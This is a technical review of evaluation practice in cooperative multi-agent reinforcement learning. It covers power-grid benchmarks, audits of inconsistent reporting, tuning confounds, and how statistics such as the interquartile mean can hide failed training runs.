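# Benchmarks and evaluation standards for safe and reliable multi-agent reinforcement learning

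## What is cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, and what can go wrong with it?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. An agent is a program that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it learns to choose actions that bring more reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) lists warehouse robots, traffic signals, autonomous driving and power systems among the applications. Research groups mostly compare their algorithms in simulators, usually by average return, which is the total reward a team collects in one episode, averaged over many episodes.

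### A power grid with several agents

Large power grids usually have more than one operator, each in control of its own area. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a toy grid of four substations. Each transmission line between them has a limit of 210 megawatts. Two agents run the grid, each in charge of some of the substations. When a line exceeds its limit, an agent can "split a bus", which means redistributing the generators, loads and lines at one substation between two internal connection points so that power takes a different route. The other agent can stay idle.

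The full benchmark has grids of 14, 36 and 118 substations. The agents act every five simulated minutes, in episodes that last a week to a month. A substation with seven connected elements allows 63 rearrangements, and one agent on the largest grid has 65,706 actions to choose from. If a line stays overloaded for more than three steps, the simulator disconnects it, which pushes its power onto other lines. The episode ends early if part of the grid becomes cut off or demand goes unmet.

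In the tasks where agents rearrange substations, the whole team receives one reward, a weighted sum of terms for keeping the grid running, avoiding overloads and limiting cost. The agents cannot tell from this reward whose action helped. In the decentralised version, each agent observes only its own substations and some shared information about the lines that cross into a neighbour's area.

### The Dec-POMDP

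The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Informally, the world is in some state that no agent fully observes. At each step, all agents act at once, the state changes, each agent receives its own partial observation, and the team receives a single reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the agents' current actions.

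Formally, and with one change to Amato's notation, a Dec-POMDP is a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

- I is the set of agents, here the two grid controllers.
- S is the set of states, with a distribution b₀ over starting states. A grid's state includes every line loading, generator output and demand.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes a joint action **a**.
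- T is the transition function: T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′.
- R is the reward function: R(s, **a**) is the one number that the whole team receives.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive.
- O is the observation function, which gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action and the resulting state.
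- H is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which can give later rewards less weight.

Each agent has a local policy πᵢ, a rule that maps its own history of actions and observations to its next action (or to probabilities over actions). The local policies together form the joint policy π. The aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected return, E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, **a**ₜ)], where t runs over the steps of the episode. Policies use histories rather than only the latest observation because one reading of a line's load does not show whether the load is rising. The main restriction of the model is that each agent can use only its own history, so agent 1 cannot base its action on something that only agent 2 has observed.

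This restriction makes the problem extremely hard. Amato calculates that for four agents, each with four actions and five possible observations, the number of possible joint policies over ten steps has more than 23 million digits. In the worst case, the computation needed to find the best one grows roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Amato also knows of no MARL algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best joint policy under partial observation. For a realistic grid, then, nobody knows the best possible return, and a return of 5,000 means little until it is compared with another algorithm's. Evaluation therefore depends heavily on how research groups make that comparison.

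### How a team learns

Most algorithms use information from a simulator that no single agent would have. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm can use every agent's observations, and even the true state, during training. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. A single controller could instead choose all the agents' actions throughout, but this needs fast and reliable communication, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

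The simplest algorithms are independent learners. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent uses its own history to estimate the return that will follow from each of its actions (the action's Q-value), and picks the action with the highest estimate. It treats its teammates as part of the environment. That environment keeps changing because the teammates are learning too, so IQL may never converge. Independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) adjusts each agent's policy directly, making good actions more probable, and limits the size of each adjustment to keep learning stable. In most implementations of IPPO, the agents share one neural network, so they are not fully independent.

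Value decomposition trains the agents' value estimates together. Value decomposition networks (VDN) approximate the value of a joint action by a sum, Q(**h**, **a**) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ), where hᵢ is agent i's history and **h** is all the histories together. After training, each agent keeps its own term and maximises it alone. QMIX replaces the sum with a learned mixing function, constrained so that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. When each agent picks its own best action, the agents therefore also pick the best joint action by the mixed estimate. The constraint does not fit tasks in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment.

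A third family uses a centralised critic, a network that estimates the value of the team's behaviour from everyone's information. The critic guides the policies during training and is not used afterwards. Multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG) pairs such a critic with policies for continuous actions, such as setting a generator's output. Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) adds a centralised critic to the limited updates of IPPO, and some form of it is now the most widely used method of this kind. The extra information does not reliably improve performance. Amato reports that MAPPO and IPPO typically perform about equally well on the standard benchmarks. Differences between leading algorithms can be so small that their ranking depends on the details of the comparison.

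### The common environments

Five environments recur in this literature:

- The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) gives each unit in a StarCraft II battle its own agent, across 23 maps.
- The Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE) is a set of small two-dimensional tasks, such as guiding a partner to a goal that only the speaker can observe.
- Overcooked is a cooking game in which players must coordinate their movements and timing in a shared kitchen.
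- Hanabi is a card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own.
- Multi-Agent MuJoCo divides the joints of one simulated robot among several agents, each observing part of the body.

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) examined 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 and found that SMAC and MPE dominated. Fewer environments are built around an engineering problem. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early one for the power grid. It models the local networks that deliver electricity to homes, where rooftop solar panels can push the voltage too high. In the smallest case, six agents each operate the electronics of one solar installation and try to keep the voltage within 5% of its nominal value.

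### Five failures that an average can hide

A team of agents controlling a power grid may earn a high average return and still break safety limits. Wang and colleagues build the voltage limit into the reward as a penalty, averaged over all points of the network. On a network with 33 points, one point outside its limit contributes only a thirty-third of its penalty, and improvements elsewhere can offset it. They therefore also report the share of time steps in which every point stays within limits. This share can still hide how many episodes contain a violation. Their training episodes last 240 steps, so a team that breaks the limit for one step in every episode is within limits 99.6% of the time. Marchesini and colleagues offer versions of their tasks that count line overloads, cut-off areas and disconnected customers as separate costs, each with its own limit. In this work, "safe" means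 only avoiding outcomes that the designer has listed. Amato distinguishes this from the wider concern about harm from many AI systems interacting.

Training can also fail. It starts from random numbers, and the same algorithm can produce a capable team from one random seed and a useless one from the next. Suppose a month-long episode has 8,064 steps, and a team scores one point for each step that the grid survives. If nine training runs produce teams that last the month and the tenth produces a team that fails at once, the average score is about 7,258. Ten teams that all lose the grid nine-tenths of the way through have the same average. An operator could discard the bad run and use another team in the first case, but would have no usable team in the second.

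A team may also do well in normal conditions but fail during a disturbance. Researchers use the term robustness for how well a trained team performs while a disturbance lasts. Two of the three grids in Marchesini and colleagues' benchmark include an "opponent", a process that disconnects power lines without warning, as a storm might. The smallest grid has only scheduled maintenance, which the agents can observe, so a high return on that grid doesn't show how well the team would handle a storm.

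Recovery is a separate property, usually called resilience. When the opponent in the benchmark disconnects a line, no one can reconnect it until a cooldown period ends. One team might then restore a layout that keeps lines well below their limits within the hour. Another might leave neighbouring lines close to their limits for days and survive only because nothing else happens. If the reward comes mainly from survival, the two teams will earn similar returns. The benchmark also has an optional hand-written rule that takes over whenever all line loadings are low. In tasks where agents adjust generators, the rule first tries to reconnect any available line. Rewards keep accruing while the rule acts, so it may account for part of a good return.

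The last failure occurs when an agent's partner changes. Suppose two agents control neighbouring areas of a power grid, and a line on the border is overloaded. Either agent can relieve it, but if both act they overload a different line. Agents that train together will settle on who acts, and either arrangement works equally well. But if the neighbouring operator then installs an agent from a training run that settled on the opposite arrangement, both agents will act or both will wait. Amato gives a minimal example in which two agents each have two actions that look equally good, and the team does well only if their choices match. Agents trained together typically develop such conventions, which *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) describes as efficient but arbitrary, and brittle with unfamiliar partners. The original pair's average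 return doesn't measure this brittleness. Only cross-play does, by testing agents with partners from other training runs or algorithms, or with people.

### Benchmark, baseline, protocol and standard

Four tools can help to expose these failures, though people often use their names loosely. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with agreed measurements, and researchers can build cost signals, sudden disconnections or unfamiliar partners into it. It works only to the extent that it stays fixed. Marchesini and colleagues let users redraw the boundaries between agents and change what each agent observes. This is useful for research, but it means that two groups can report results on the same grid for different problems. SMAC has a similar weakness. Gorsane and colleagues found no agreed set of maps for it, so researchers can choose maps after seeing their results.

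A baseline is an existing algorithm or simple rule that a new algorithm is compared against. Marchesini and colleagues supply code for MAPPO, a version of MAPPO that accounts for cost limits, and QPLEX, a more flexible relative of QMIX. Shared code makes it harder for a new algorithm to win just because the baseline was run badly. The significance of a win also depends on which baseline is used. Wang and colleagues included two conventional controllers, a simple rule that reacts to local voltage and a central optimiser with a full model of the network. The learned controller did not clearly beat the simple rule, which a comparison of learning algorithms alone would not have shown.

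An evaluation protocol is the set of rules for training and testing algorithms and for analysing and reporting the results. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained each algorithm with five random seeds, tested it every 20 episodes on ten randomly chosen episodes, and reported the median and the middle half of the results. Rules like these can reveal a failed training run, but not a safety breach that the benchmark doesn't record.

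A formal standard is a document that a recognised body, such as the engineering association IEEE, adopts through a set procedure. Electrical engineers already follow such standards, and Wang and colleagues gave their simulated solar equipment 20% spare capacity to satisfy an IEEE grid code. A standard can set a minimum level of performance that a regulator or buyer can then require, but only for properties that people know how to measure consistently. Gorsane and colleagues use "standardised" in the title of their protocol, but it is a proposal from researchers, and research groups can publish without following it.

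## Can published results be compared across research groups?

Published results mostly cannot be compared across research groups, because groups choose their own maps, settings and summary statistics, and many leave out details needed to repeat the test. Several groups have also carefully tuned older algorithms and found that they matched or beat newer ones that had reportedly outperformed them.

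### An audit of 75 papers

Gorsane and colleagues found their 75 papers by searching a preprint server for phrases such as "MARL evaluation" and following up reference lists, finishing in April 2022. They kept peer-reviewed papers in English that dealt only with cooperative MARL. They believe the set includes all the major algorithms based on deep learning, though they do not claim it covers the whole field. They used another 37 papers that did not meet the selection criteria as a comparison group.

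They then coded each paper by hand, recording the algorithms, environments, maps, software versions and number of training runs. They also recorded how often the team was tested during training, the number of episodes per test, the method of averaging results, and the measure of spread. Where a paper had only a graph, they read the final score off it, to within 5%. They also had to reconcile names, since some early papers used "DQN" for independent Q-learning and others used "MADQN". The data therefore contain some judgement calls, but they are public, so anyone can check them.

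| Detail | Papers without it (of 75) |
|---|---|
| Length of training | 10 |
| How the authors averaged across training runs | 21 |
| Number of independent training runs | 22 |
| Any measure of spread | 26 |
| Public code | 39 |
| Number of test episodes | 49 |
| How often the authors tested the team during training | 55 |
| A statistical test | 74 |

The 26 papers that report no measure of spread, a third of the literature, give no estimate of uncertainty. In some of them, the authors trained each algorithm only once, so they had no spread to report. Missing details about testing also matter. If authors report the best score a team of agents reached during training, a research group that tests 200 times has more chances of a lucky result than one that tests 20 times, and readers cannot correct for this without knowing the testing interval.

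### One algorithm, many scores

QMIX appears in 35 of the 75 papers, more than any other algorithm. If results were comparable, its score on a given StarCraft map would be about the same in every paper. Gorsane and colleagues found large discrepancies on several maps and examined one, MMM2, closely. Differences in software version and training length explained part of the spread. But scores still differed among papers that matched on both and on every other evaluation detail they reported, so the remaining causes must lie in unreported details.

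Two 2021 studies that tested QMIX on the hardest SMAC maps give an idea of the size of the problem. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu et al., 2021) used QMIX as a baseline for MAPPO. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding et al., 2021) studied QMIX itself, first with ordinary settings, then with a general set of improved settings, and finally with settings tuned for each map. The table shows the percentage of games that QMIX won. Most map names list the units on each side, so in 27m_vs_30m, 27 marines fight 30.

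| Study and settings | MMM2 | 27m_vs_30m | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | corridor | 6h_vs_8z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, before tuning | 98 | 56 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hu and colleagues, general settings | 100 | 100 | 75 | 100 | 84 |
| Hu and colleagues, tuned for each map | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 93 |
| Yu and colleagues, tuned | 88 | 39 | 83 | 84 | 9 |

Both groups searched for good settings for QMIX, but on the 6h_vs_8z map one group's version won 9% of its games and the other's won 84% or more. Whether a new algorithm that won 60% appeared to beat QMIX would depend on which result it was compared with. The two groups' results are not strictly comparable, because the groups summarised their training runs differently. A reader who takes a baseline score from an earlier paper faces the same difficulty.

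### How the choice of maps changes the winner

Even if research groups agreed on settings, they could still choose different maps. To show how much this choice matters, Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the experiment that launched SMAC in 2019. SMAC's creators had released their raw data, which cover five training runs on each of 14 maps for IQL, VDN, QMIX and an older centralised-critic method called COMA. They had concluded that QMIX was the best of the four. Gorsane and colleagues applied newer statistical tools to all 14 maps and reached the same conclusion, finding that QMIX learned faster than VDN and had better final performance.

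They then repeated the analysis with the same training runs but only six of the 14 maps: corridor, 5m_vs_6m, 2s_vs_1sc, 6h_vs_8z, bane_vs_bane and 3s_vs_5z. They graded two of these as easy, two as medium and two as hard. Both this mix and this number of maps are common in published work. On these six maps, VDN and QMIX did not differ in performance, and VDN learned faster.

One reason is probably that some maps don't distinguish between the two algorithms. Hu and colleagues note that in the original experiment neither QMIX nor VDN won any games on corridor or 6h_vs_8z, and that VDN is already effective on the easy maps. A subset weighted towards maps where both algorithms fail or both succeed will make them look equal.

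The reanalysis shows that a research group could pick maps to suit its own algorithm without breaking any rule, though it does not establish that any group has done so. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, so a group that runs all 14 and reports six has a good chance of finding a set that favors its algorithm. The choice would not stand out, because papers already vary in the maps they use. Gorsane and colleagues counted 39 different SMAC scenarios in the literature, more than the 23 official maps, and half of the 39 appeared in only one or two papers.

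### What changed in 2022, and what did not

*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) extended the audit with 29 papers published between April and December 2022. Several of the team had worked on the first audit, and they applied the same standards. However, they drew only on leading conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, so the newer papers might be expected to look better even if the field had not changed.

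Some evaluation practices improved. The new papers used fewer of the easy SMAC maps, which nearly every recent algorithm solves. Some outdated baselines also declined, with COMA disappearing and MADDPG becoming less common. However, only 16% of the new papers used MAPPO as a baseline, despite its strong results, and independent learners, which show whether centralised training adds anything, had become rare.

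Reporting in 2022 showed no sign of the broad improvement that the first audit had called for. The share of papers that gave the number of evaluation runs had risen to 75% in 2021 but fell to 63% in 2022. About a fifth of the new papers did not explain how they averaged their results. Singh and colleagues found no meaningful change in the reporting of measures of spread. Their figures, 33.8% for the earlier period and 31% for 2022, appear to be the shares of papers that gave none. QMIX's reported scores still varied widely between papers, and the variation had shrunk noticeably only on easy maps. With so few papers, a shift of several percentage points may be due to chance.

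No later audit of comparable scope appears to exist, so systematic evidence of how cooperative MARL papers usually report results stops at the end of 2022. Claims about more recent practice rest on individual papers.

### How much of the reported progress was tuning?

Every algorithm in this field has settings that the researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate, the size of the neural networks and how long the agents explore at random. Searching for good values, called tuning, takes many training runs, and researchers have more reason to tune their own algorithm than a baseline. A gain over the baseline can therefore come from the new idea, the extra tuning or both. Four studies published between 2021 and 2024 tried to separate the two effects.

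In 2021, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues ran a broad comparison of existing algorithms under a single procedure. They found that methods based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), including IPPO and MAPPO, often performed competitively. Most research groups had neglected these methods, believing that they needed far too much experience to learn. The comparison did not settle whether that belief was correct, because the team gave algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, as PPO does, ten times as many training steps as algorithms that reuse stored experience. They reasoned that the extra steps take little additional time with modern simulators.

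Yu and colleagues removed this advantage. They compared MAPPO and IPPO with established algorithms in four environments, using a similar amount of experience for each, and searched over as many hyperparameter settings for their own versions of QMIX and MADDPG as for PPO. On SMAC, they trained each algorithm six times on each of the 23 maps. Their best version of MAPPO had a higher median win rate than QMIX on 22 maps and tied on the other, but the gap was small on most maps.

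MAPPO was little more than PPO, a standard single-agent algorithm, with a centralised critic. Yu and colleagues attribute its success to the choice of settings. Single-agent researchers commonly divide each batch of experience into 32 or 64 parts and update the network on each part in turn. When Yu and colleagues divided it into only four, MAPPO failed on every map they selected, whereas leaving the batch whole gave the best results on 22 of 23 maps. A group that used the usual single-agent settings would have concluded that PPO does not work for teams of agents.

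They designed a special input for MAPPO's critic that combined global information with each agent's own view and left out duplicated features, but they gave QMIX's mixing network only the standard global state. Some of MAPPO's lead may come from this input, even though both methods received the same number of trials. For some other methods, including RODE, they copied scores from earlier papers instead of running the algorithms again.

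Hu and colleagues asked the same question about the successors of QMIX. Most of these algorithms were designed to relax the constraint on QMIX's mixing function, and each group had reported better results than QMIX on SMAC. Their code also differed from the original QMIX in ways unrelated to the constraint. Hu and colleagues tested such differences one at a time on QMIX. For example, extending the period of random exploration from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raised the win rate on 6h_vs_8z by 38%, but extending it to a million made training collapse.

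They then ran the same kind of search for every algorithm, choosing settings on two maps and testing on nine hard maps and a simple pursuit task. QMIX had the highest average score, at 94.9%. Three of its successors, Qatten, QPLEX and WQMIX, scored between 90.5% and 92.7%, and even VDN, an older and simpler algorithm, reached 91.2%. These differences are much smaller than QMIX's jump from 0% to 100% on the corridor map, which came from changing settings alone.

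This evidence is too limited to show that QMIX is the best algorithm. Hu and colleagues used five training runs per algorithm, and the two maps on which they chose settings were also among the nine test maps. Using the same settings for every algorithm can also favour one of them. To make the networks comparable in size, Hu and colleagues cut the critic of one rival, LICA, from about 29.7 million parameters to 389,000, and LICA then averaged only 29.2%. The study does support the narrower conclusion that the published victories over QMIX on SMAC were no evidence that relaxing the constraint helps.

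A replication from the neighbouring field of competitive games suggests that poor documentation is usually a bigger obstacle than false results. Walton and Lisy (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, tried to reproduce published results for a range of algorithms, mainly on small poker games. They matched or exceeded most of them, but for several algorithms they first had to search for new settings because the default or published ones did not work. They could not reproduce the result for one neural-network method on two larger games.

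### The same problem in learning from recorded data

In offline MARL, agents learn only from recorded data and cannot try out actions in a simulator, which is useful when experiments on the real system would be dangerous or expensive. In *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL*, Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024) examined five papers from leading venues and found that no SMAC map was used in all five. All five groups reported beating a multi-agent version of conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method that discourages agents from overrating actions missing from the data. These baselines had roughly the same name, but the groups had implemented them differently, and only one group had released its full code.

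To see whether this mattered, Formanek and colleagues built two plausible versions of multi-agent CQL, one based on QMIX and one on MADDPG. The MADDPG version did better on the map 8m and the QMIX version did better on 5m_vs_6m, so a group could truthfully report beating "multi-agent CQL" after beating only the weaker version. Training length could also change the ranking. On 8m, the QMIX version outperformed simple imitation of the recorded actions after 25,000 training steps but did worse after 50,000.

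In their main test, Formanek and colleagues trained four simple baselines on the original papers' datasets and compared the results with the published scores. Some data were no longer available, including all 62 datasets from one paper, whose download failed, so the comparison covered 47 datasets. They trained each baseline ten times and kept its settings fixed within each environment. On 35 of the 47 datasets, at least one of their baselines matched or surpassed the best published result.

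The figure needs careful interpretation because Formanek and colleagues picked the better of two baselines for each dataset and counted a statistical tie as a match. With the small samples typical of this work, a tie can hide a real difference. However, they did not tune for individual maps, and their baselines often won by a wide margin. If three-quarters of the claimed advances disappear when compared with well-implemented simple methods, most of the apparent progress in those five papers is in doubt.

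### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent work suggests that algorithm rankings can still change with the choice of tasks. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) ran 11 algorithms on tasks without an opposing team, such as foraging, warehouse delivery and cooking. Three newer methods had excelled on SMAC or a football simulator by encouraging agents to explore, but they did much worse than standard methods on these tasks. In the largest foraging task, for example, MAA2C, an older actor-critic method, averaged 0.71 and MAPPO averaged 0.57, while none of the three exceeded 0.04.

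This is strong evidence that success on SMAC does not carry over automatically, but weaker evidence about the effect of tuning. After preliminary trials in which tuning made no significant difference, Papadopoulos and colleagues kept the settings that the original authors had suggested or that came with the code. The newer methods may therefore have run with settings chosen for quite different tasks. Training time is an obvious reason not to search more widely. On the warehouse tasks, MAA2C needed nine hours of training on average, and EMC, one of the three exploration methods, needed 19 days.

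*MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a benchmark for competing teams, reports how its developers tuned their baselines, which few of the earlier papers did. One search took 54 training runs. The developers accepted a change to a baseline only if it raised the average over three seeds by more than two points and won on at least two of the three. These details let readers judge how thoroughly the baselines were tuned. They also show that the tuning was uneven, since the developers varied two settings for QMIX but tried only one or two learning-rate changes for each PPO method, none of which met the rule.

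*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory book, still calls MARL evaluation fragile and notes that a method can look strong because of a particular map, seed or implementation detail. It is unknown how much tuning contributes to the newest results, because neither of these recent comparisons gave every algorithm an equal hyperparameter search.

### Why this is a safety problem

To check a claim that a new algorithm is "more reliable" than MAPPO, a reader needs to know how much the results of both algorithms vary between training runs. A third of the audited papers don't report this, and the average alone can mislead. On the map 3s5z_vs_3s6z, Yu and colleagues report a slightly higher median win rate for MAPPO than for QMIX, 84.4% against 82.8%, but MAPPO's standard deviation is 34 percentage points and QMIX's is about five. Anyone who can train only once and cannot tolerate a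 bad run should probably prefer QMIX here. On another map, the copied figures for RODE show a median of 100% with a standard deviation of 46 points, which is possible only if some runs produced teams that lost most of their games.

Reliability depends on tuning, so reporting the spread between training runs would not be enough. Yu and colleagues found that rescaling the critic's targets to a standard range reduced this spread on some maps. Limiting each policy update more tightly also made results more consistent, but slowed learning. If a group applies these techniques to its new algorithm and leaves the baseline at its default settings, the new algorithm will look more reliable even if its central idea contributes nothing. An operator who then adopts that idea in a different system with different settings may get none of the reported improvement in reliability.

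Published results are even less useful for checking claims about safety limits. Win rate, return and reward were by far the most common measures in the papers that Gorsane and colleagues coded, and none of the three separately shows how often a team broke a limit. A claim that an algorithm halves the number of line overloads will often have no earlier figure to compare with, even a badly reported one. Singh and colleagues point out that people cannot use methods that behave very inconsistently where safety is a priority, but buyers currently have no dependable way to identify those methods from published results.

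## How should two algorithms be compared so that bad runs and rare failures show?

To compare two algorithms, researchers need many training runs of each, many test episodes for every trained team, and at least one statistic that depends on the worst results. Gorsane and colleagues published the most detailed protocol for cooperative MARL alongside their 2022 audit. The protocol requires more training runs than most papers had used, but its headline statistic does not depend on how bad the lowest quarter of the scores are, and its tests are too short to detect rare failures.

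### The 2022 protocol

The protocol has seven steps:

1. Tune every algorithm, including the baselines, with the same compute budget.
2. Train each algorithm ten times on each task. Algorithms that reuse stored experience, such as QMIX, train for 2 million steps. Algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, such as MAPPO, train for 20 million.
3. Every 10,000 steps, test the current joint policy on 32 episodes. Record the mean return with a 95% confidence interval, and any measure specific to the environment, such as the win rate.
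4. Take the best joint policy from each training run and test it on 320 episodes. The mean is the run's "absolute" return.
5. Rescale the absolute returns on each task so that they lie between 0 and 1.
6. Put the rescaled returns in a table with one row per training run and one column per task, and compute summary statistics from the whole table.
7. Publish the settings, the code, the raw test data and the results for every task.

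The audited papers, which leaned towards early work on SMAC, most often used 32 episodes and 10,000 steps. The figure of ten training runs comes from advice for single-agent reinforcement learning. Gorsane and colleagues offer all three numbers as defaults and urge the designers of each environment to set better ones. They did not derive the numbers from a failure rate that a test should detect.

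Tuning budgets can be equal per algorithm or per setting tuned. In *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wijesundara, Baisero and colleagues (2026) used the protocol's statistics to compare a new algorithm, MARS, with MAPPO and a variant called MASPO. The three algorithms differ in how they limit each policy update. The comparison covered 47 tasks in eight environments, with ten training runs each. Algorithms with a single limit received 40 tuning trials per task, and those with separate upper and lower limits, including MARS, received 80. A larger search space is a fair reason for more trials, but the extra trials also gave MARS twice as many chances to find good settings by luck. On two tasks, the researchers gave MAPPO and MASPO separate limits as well, and MARS still earned higher or steadier returns. On the other 45 tasks,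 the extra trials may explain part of its lead.

### Rescaled scores depend on the other algorithms

Returns on different tasks have different units, so researchers have to rescale them before pooling them. The protocol uses the lowest and highest returns that any of the compared algorithms achieved on the task:

score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

A return of 80 scores 0.5 if the returns on that task range from 70 to 90. Adding a weak algorithm that returns 0 raises that score to 0.89, even though the team and the task are the same.

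The choice of which other algorithms to include can even reverse a ranking. Suppose algorithm A has a return of 90 on the first task and 80 on the second, while algorithm B has 80 on the first and 90 on the second. With no other algorithm in the comparison, they tie. The table shows their average scores after a third algorithm is added.

| Returns of the third algorithm | Average score of A | Average score of B |
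|---|---|---|
| 0 on the first task, 70 on the second | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 70 on the first task, 0 on the second | 0.94 | 0.75 |

A very low return stretches the scale on one task, so a ten-point gap there hardly counts. A research group that includes an outdated baseline can therefore unintentionally change which of the two algorithms of interest ranks higher.

For the same reason, readers cannot compare rescaled scores across papers. Wijesundara and colleagues give MAPPO a score of 0.36 on a set of warehouse tasks, which describes only its position relative to the algorithms in that comparison. Fixed reference points would avoid the problem. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), for example, assigns a score of 1 to an expert's performance. The designers of a MARL environment could publish two such points for each task, perhaps the returns of a random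 team and a simple hand-written controller. Win rates need no rescaling because they already have a fixed scale.

### The summary statistics

The protocol takes its statistical tools from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). That paper covers single-agent learning, where benchmarks had come to require so much compute that groups trained each algorithm only a few times. Most papers compared mean or median scores and ignored the uncertainty that comes from so few runs. Gorsane and colleagues argue that the same tools suit cooperative MARL, because a team with a shared reward has only one return to track.

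For a table of M tasks with N training runs on each, the statistics are as follows:

- The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the middle half of the scores. With n = M × N scores in order of size, it leaves out the lowest ⌊n/4⌋ and the highest ⌊n/4⌋ (n/4 rounded down) and averages the rest.
- A stratified bootstrap interval expresses the uncertainty of the IQM or another statistic. A program draws N runs at random from the actual runs on each task, allowing repeats, and recomputes the statistic. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. "Stratified" means that the program draws separately within each task.
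- The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of algorithm A beats a random run of algorithm B on the same task, averaged over tasks: (1/M) Σₘ P(Aₘ > Bₘ). A tie counts as half a win.
- A performance profile is a curve, F(τ), that gives the share of scores above each threshold τ.
- The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target score, usually 1. For a score x the shortfall is max(0, 1 − x), so a score above the target cannot make up for one below it.

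Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean (IQM) to the mean because a few extreme scores can dominate a mean, and to the median because a median varies more from one set of training runs to the next. These are good reasons when the aim is to estimate typical performance from a handful of runs.

### What the interquartile mean leaves out

Suppose that, on the same task, algorithm A scores 0.9 in eight of its ten training runs and 0 in the other two, while algorithm B scores 0.8 in all ten.

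| Statistic | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| IQM | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the IQM | 0.45 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.80 |
| Probability of improvement over the other | 80% | 20% |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of runs that score above 0.5 | 80% | 100% |

With ten runs, the IQM leaves out the two lowest scores, which are A's two failures. Those failures don't lower A's IQM, but a third would cut it to 0.75. The probability of improvement also favours A, because it measures how often A beats B and not by how much. A beats B by 0.1 four times out of five and loses by 0.8 the rest of the time, so an operator who can train only once would probably want B.

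Readers need not rely on the IQM alone, because the protocol also requires performance profiles and the optimality gap, and both expose the failed runs. A's profile starts at 80% instead of 100%. Its optimality gap is 0.28, when ten runs at 0.9 would have given 0.10. The interval around the IQM is also a warning sign, since it extends down to 0.45 because some random redraws contain three or more failures.

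The reply works well for a single task but less well for a whole benchmark. Ten runs on each of 14 tasks give 140 scores, and the IQM leaves out the lowest 35. If an algorithm failed in every run on three tasks, its IQM would be the same whether those 30 scores were 0 or just below the middle half. The performance profile would show about a fifth of the scores near zero, but it would look much the same if the algorithm failed in two runs out of ten on every task. The difference matters to an operator, who could avoid three kinds of task but not a risk of failure on all of them. Only the results for each run on each task show which case is true.

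The optimality gap gives no extra weight to the worst runs. After the protocol rescales the scores, none can exceed 1, so the gap to a target of 1 equals one minus the mean. The gap is still useful because it includes the scores that the IQM leaves out.

Real training runs split in this way. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) tested a single-agent algorithm on a standard problem in which an underpowered car must build up momentum to climb a hill. A run either solved the problem, with a return of about −130, or failed with exactly −200. Over ten runs, eight solved it and the mean was −144.9. An earlier set of three runs of the same algorithm happened to include two failures, and its mean was −178.6. An IQM over the ten runs would have been close to −130, with no sign of the two failures. The paper reports the count, eight successes in ten, which is easier to interpret than any average.

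*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the IQM because its returns sometimes fell into two clusters or had extreme values. With nine training runs, the IQM left out the two best and the two worst. This gives a steadier estimate of the typical run, but if the lower cluster contains only one or two runs, the IQM excludes all of them.

### Picking the best checkpoint

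The absolute return comes from *GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a study of exploration in single-agent learning. At the time, researchers usually averaged the return over the last 100 test episodes, ten from each of the last ten checkpoints (saved versions of the policy). Colas and colleagues objected that an average over different policies means little, and that it ignores a good policy from earlier in training that a user would have saved. To calculate the absolute return, they tested the best policy from the whole run on 100 episodes. They reported both figures.

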